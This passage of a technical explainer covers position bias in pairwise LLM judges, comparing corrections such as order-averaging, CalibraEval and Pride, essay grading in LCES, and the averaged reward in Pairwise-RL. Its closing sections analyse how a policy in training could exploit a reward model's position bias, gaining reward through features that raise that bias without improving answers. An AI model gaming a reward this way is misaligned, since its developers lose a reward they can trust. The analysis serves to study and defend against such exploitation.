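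Their formula for combining probabilities is sigmoid(p(a,b) − p(b,a)). It gives the same winner as the two averages described earlier, which is enough for sorting. But because the difference lies between −1 and 1, the result stays between 0.27 and 0.73, however extreme the model's probabilities are. A developer who needs a usable probability should average the probabilities or logits instead.

### Cheaper corrections

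Averaging doubles the number of model calls. The alternative that takes the least compute is to tell the judge to ignore the order. In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested such an instruction with six general models on three benchmarks. On average, it made five of the six less consistent.

Randomizing the order of the responses takes no extra computation and keeps position bias from systematically favouring one of the two systems being compared. But the bias still fully affects each verdict, so randomizing doesn't help someone who needs the right answer on a particular pair. Subtracting a single estimated offset corrects the average bias but not its variation between pairs.

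A developer who needs only the winner can sometimes skip the second run without changing the result. Suppose tests show that the position part never exceeds 1.0 in either direction. If the first run gives a logit above 2.0, the content part must be above 1.0, so the second run can't change the verdict. The same holds below −2.0, so only pairs with a first probability between 0.12 and 0.88 need a second run. Most of the skipped runs are on easy pairs, and skipping them safely depends on a reliable limit for the position part.

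CalibraEval addresses a further complication. In most prompts the first response also carries the label "A", so an ordinary swap changes both its place and its label. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues record the judge's probability of answering "A" in three arrangements of responses x and y:

1. x comes first as A, and y comes second as B.
2. y comes first as B, and x comes second as A. The places have changed, but each response has kept its label.
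3. y comes first as A, and x comes second as B. Both the places and the labels have changed.

An unbiased judge would give the same probability in the first two arrangements, and the probabilities in the first and third would add up to 1. Without human labels, the method fits a rising curve that corrects the raw probabilities so they meet these two conditions as closely as possible. An extra term pushes the corrected values for the first and third arrangements apart, because a curve that turned every probability into 0.5 would otherwise meet both conditions perfectly.

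The table shows how well verdicts agreed across arrangements, averaged over the three benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. "One offset" is Pride, an earlier method that estimates a single position bias for each judge and divides it out.

| Judge | Uncorrected | One offset | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
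| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

The single offset produced most of the improvement for the two weaker judges. Neither method changed much for GPT-4o. Both conditions on the curve contributed. On RewardBench, ChatGPT's agreement rose from 20.1 to 27.4 with only the first condition, to 26.8 with only the second, and to 32.0 with both. Its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.1%.

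Even the corrected ChatGPT was far from consistent, and a curve of this kind can't fix the remaining errors. One pair might have a content part of 0.4 and no position part, and another a content part of −0.6 and a position part of 1.0. The first run gives both pairs a logit of 0.4, or a probability of 0.60, so the curve corrects them identically, although the first response should win in one pair and the second response in the other. A second run with the order swapped distinguishes them, giving −0.4 for the first pair and 1.6 for the second.

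The saving also depends on how many pairs one uses to fit the curve. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues fitted it on the whole test set, which takes three runs per pair, more than averaging does. Fitting it on 10% of the pairs and judging the rest once would take 1.2 runs per pair. For ChatGPT, a 10% sample gave more than 85% of the improvement from fitting on the whole set. Li and colleagues compared the method with other calibration methods but not with averaging over both orders.

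### Which models benefit most

If the second run takes a lot of compute, it makes sense to use it on inconsistent models first. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) provide evidence for this from essay grading. They had five general models compare pairs of essays and trained a small network to turn 5,000 comparisons into a score for each essay. When a model gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders, they recorded the comparison as a tie, with a target of 0.5.

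The table shows how often each model's verdict changed with the order, and how well the final scores agreed with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. ASAP contains essays by school students, and TOEFL11 contains essays by learners of English.

| Model | ASAP: changed (%) | ASAP: agreement, without → with correction | TOEFL11: changed (%) | TOEFL11: agreement, without → with correction |
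|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8 | 0.611 → 0.617 | 51.4 | 0.510 → 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8 | 0.630 → 0.635 | 39.0 | 0.588 → 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 0.661 → 0.670 | 23.8 | 0.628 → 0.633 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 0.649 → 0.653 | 17.0 | 0.648 → 0.645 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8 | 0.633 → 0.630 | 10.5 | 0.664 → 0.658 |

On TOEFL11, the benefit of averaging follows the rate of changed verdicts exactly, ranging from a gain of 0.026 for the least consistent model to a loss of 0.006 for the most consistent. On ASAP, the pattern is weaker, and no model gained more than 0.009.

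These gains are small given that some models change up to half their verdicts when the order is swapped. This is probably because each essay comes first in some of its many comparisons and second in others, so much of the position bias cancels when the network fits the scores. The correction also needs two calls per pair. Shibata and Miyamura found that scores improve with more comparisons, so for the consistent models, spending the extra calls on new pairs might have helped more.

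The tie rule is less harmful here than on LLMBar because a tie isn't automatically an error. It only pulls the two essays' scores together, and other comparisons can still separate them.

### The averaged reward in Pairwise-RL

In reinforcement learning, the stakes are higher because the language model in training, called the policy, changes in response to the reward model's outputs. A joint model can't score a response alone, so Xu and colleagues give it a fixed reference answer for each prompt. They sample several answers from the model before reinforcement learning begins and keep the one that a pointwise reward model rates highest. Training then repeats these steps:

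1. The policy writes a new response to the prompt.
2. The reward model estimates the probability of "yes" when asked if the new response is better than the reference.
3. With the two exchanged, it estimates the probability of "no" when asked if the reference is better than the new response.
4. The reward is the mean of the two probabilities.

This reward is the average q(a,b) from earlier, with a as the new response and b as the reference, so a copy of the reference earns exactly 0.5. The method also cancels a general bias towards "yes", because "yes" favours the new response in one question and the reference in the other.

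What a given reward means depends on the reference response. In tests on a smaller model, references chosen from 30 samples gave the best overall benchmark score, 41.7, against 39.2 for a single random sample. Even using the worst of five samples as the reference gave 40.1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to more consistent reference quality. A random sample is good for some prompts and poor for others, so beating it means more on some prompts than on others.

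The second run takes more compute here than the first. Most language models use causal attention, so with the reference first, a developer can process the prompt and reference once and reuse the result for every new response. With the new response first, the model has to process the reference again each time. If the two are equally long, scoring in both orders means processing about three responses' worth of text instead of one. This gives developers a reason to always put the new response second and skip the other order.

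### What can go wrong without averaging

The new response's reward is sigmoid(s + t) if it always comes first and sigmoid(s − t) if it always comes second. Suppose t is 2.0 on every pair, and the policy writes two responses, one as good as the reference (s = 0) and one better (s = 1).

| Reward | Equal response | Better response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position part | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
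| New response always first | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| New response always second | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Probabilities averaged | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Logits averaged | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

A constant position part never changes which response gets the higher reward, but it moves both rewards to a flatter part of the sigmoid, where they are closer together. With the new response first, the difference between them is less than a third of what it would be without the position part. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and the smaller difference makes this penalty about three times as large relative to the gain in quality. Methods such as GRPO, which rescale the rewards within each group of responses, largely undo the shrinkage. Averaging the probabilities centres the rewards at 0.5 but only partly restores the difference, while averaging the logits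 restores it completely.

If the position part varies from prompt to prompt, it changes the meaning of the reward much as an unsteady reference does. Variation between responses to the same prompt is more serious, because it can give the worse response a higher reward. Suppose response c has s = 0.5 and t = 0.2, and response d has s = 0.3 and t = 1.0. If the new response always comes first, c gets 0.67 and d gets 0.79, so training favours d. With probabilities averaged over both orders, c gets 0.62 and d gets 0.56.

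If some feature of the responses consistently raises t, the policy can increase its reward by adding that feature without improving its answers. Length could plausibly be such a feature, because a longer response changes the distances between the texts and the verdict. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs might not reveal this problem, because training would move the policy towards responses with an unusually large position effect.

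Averaging the probabilities closes most of this loophole, but a losing response can still raise its reward by making the reward model more sensitive to position. At s = −1, the averaged reward is 0.27 with no position part and 0.48 with a position part of 4. The average exceeds 0.5 only if s is positive. Averaging the logits removes the incentive, because the reward then depends only on s.

Random placement also guards against position bias, and it takes less compute than averaging both orders. If a fair coin flip sets the order for each new response, the expected reward equals the average of the two probabilities, so a lean toward one position no longer raises it. However, individual rewards are noisier. In the running example, the reward would be 0.82 or 0.38 instead of a steady 0.60.

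Xu and colleagues did not compare the averaged reward with a single-order one, so they did not measure whether a policy learns to exploit position bias. They compared Pairwise-RL with standard reinforcement learning on a pointwise reward, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Pairwise-RL raised the overall score on their internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3 and did better on six of eight public benchmarks. They credit the reference answer with reducing the policy's exploitation of reward errors in general, but the comparison changes the reward model type, the use of a reference answer and the averaging at once.
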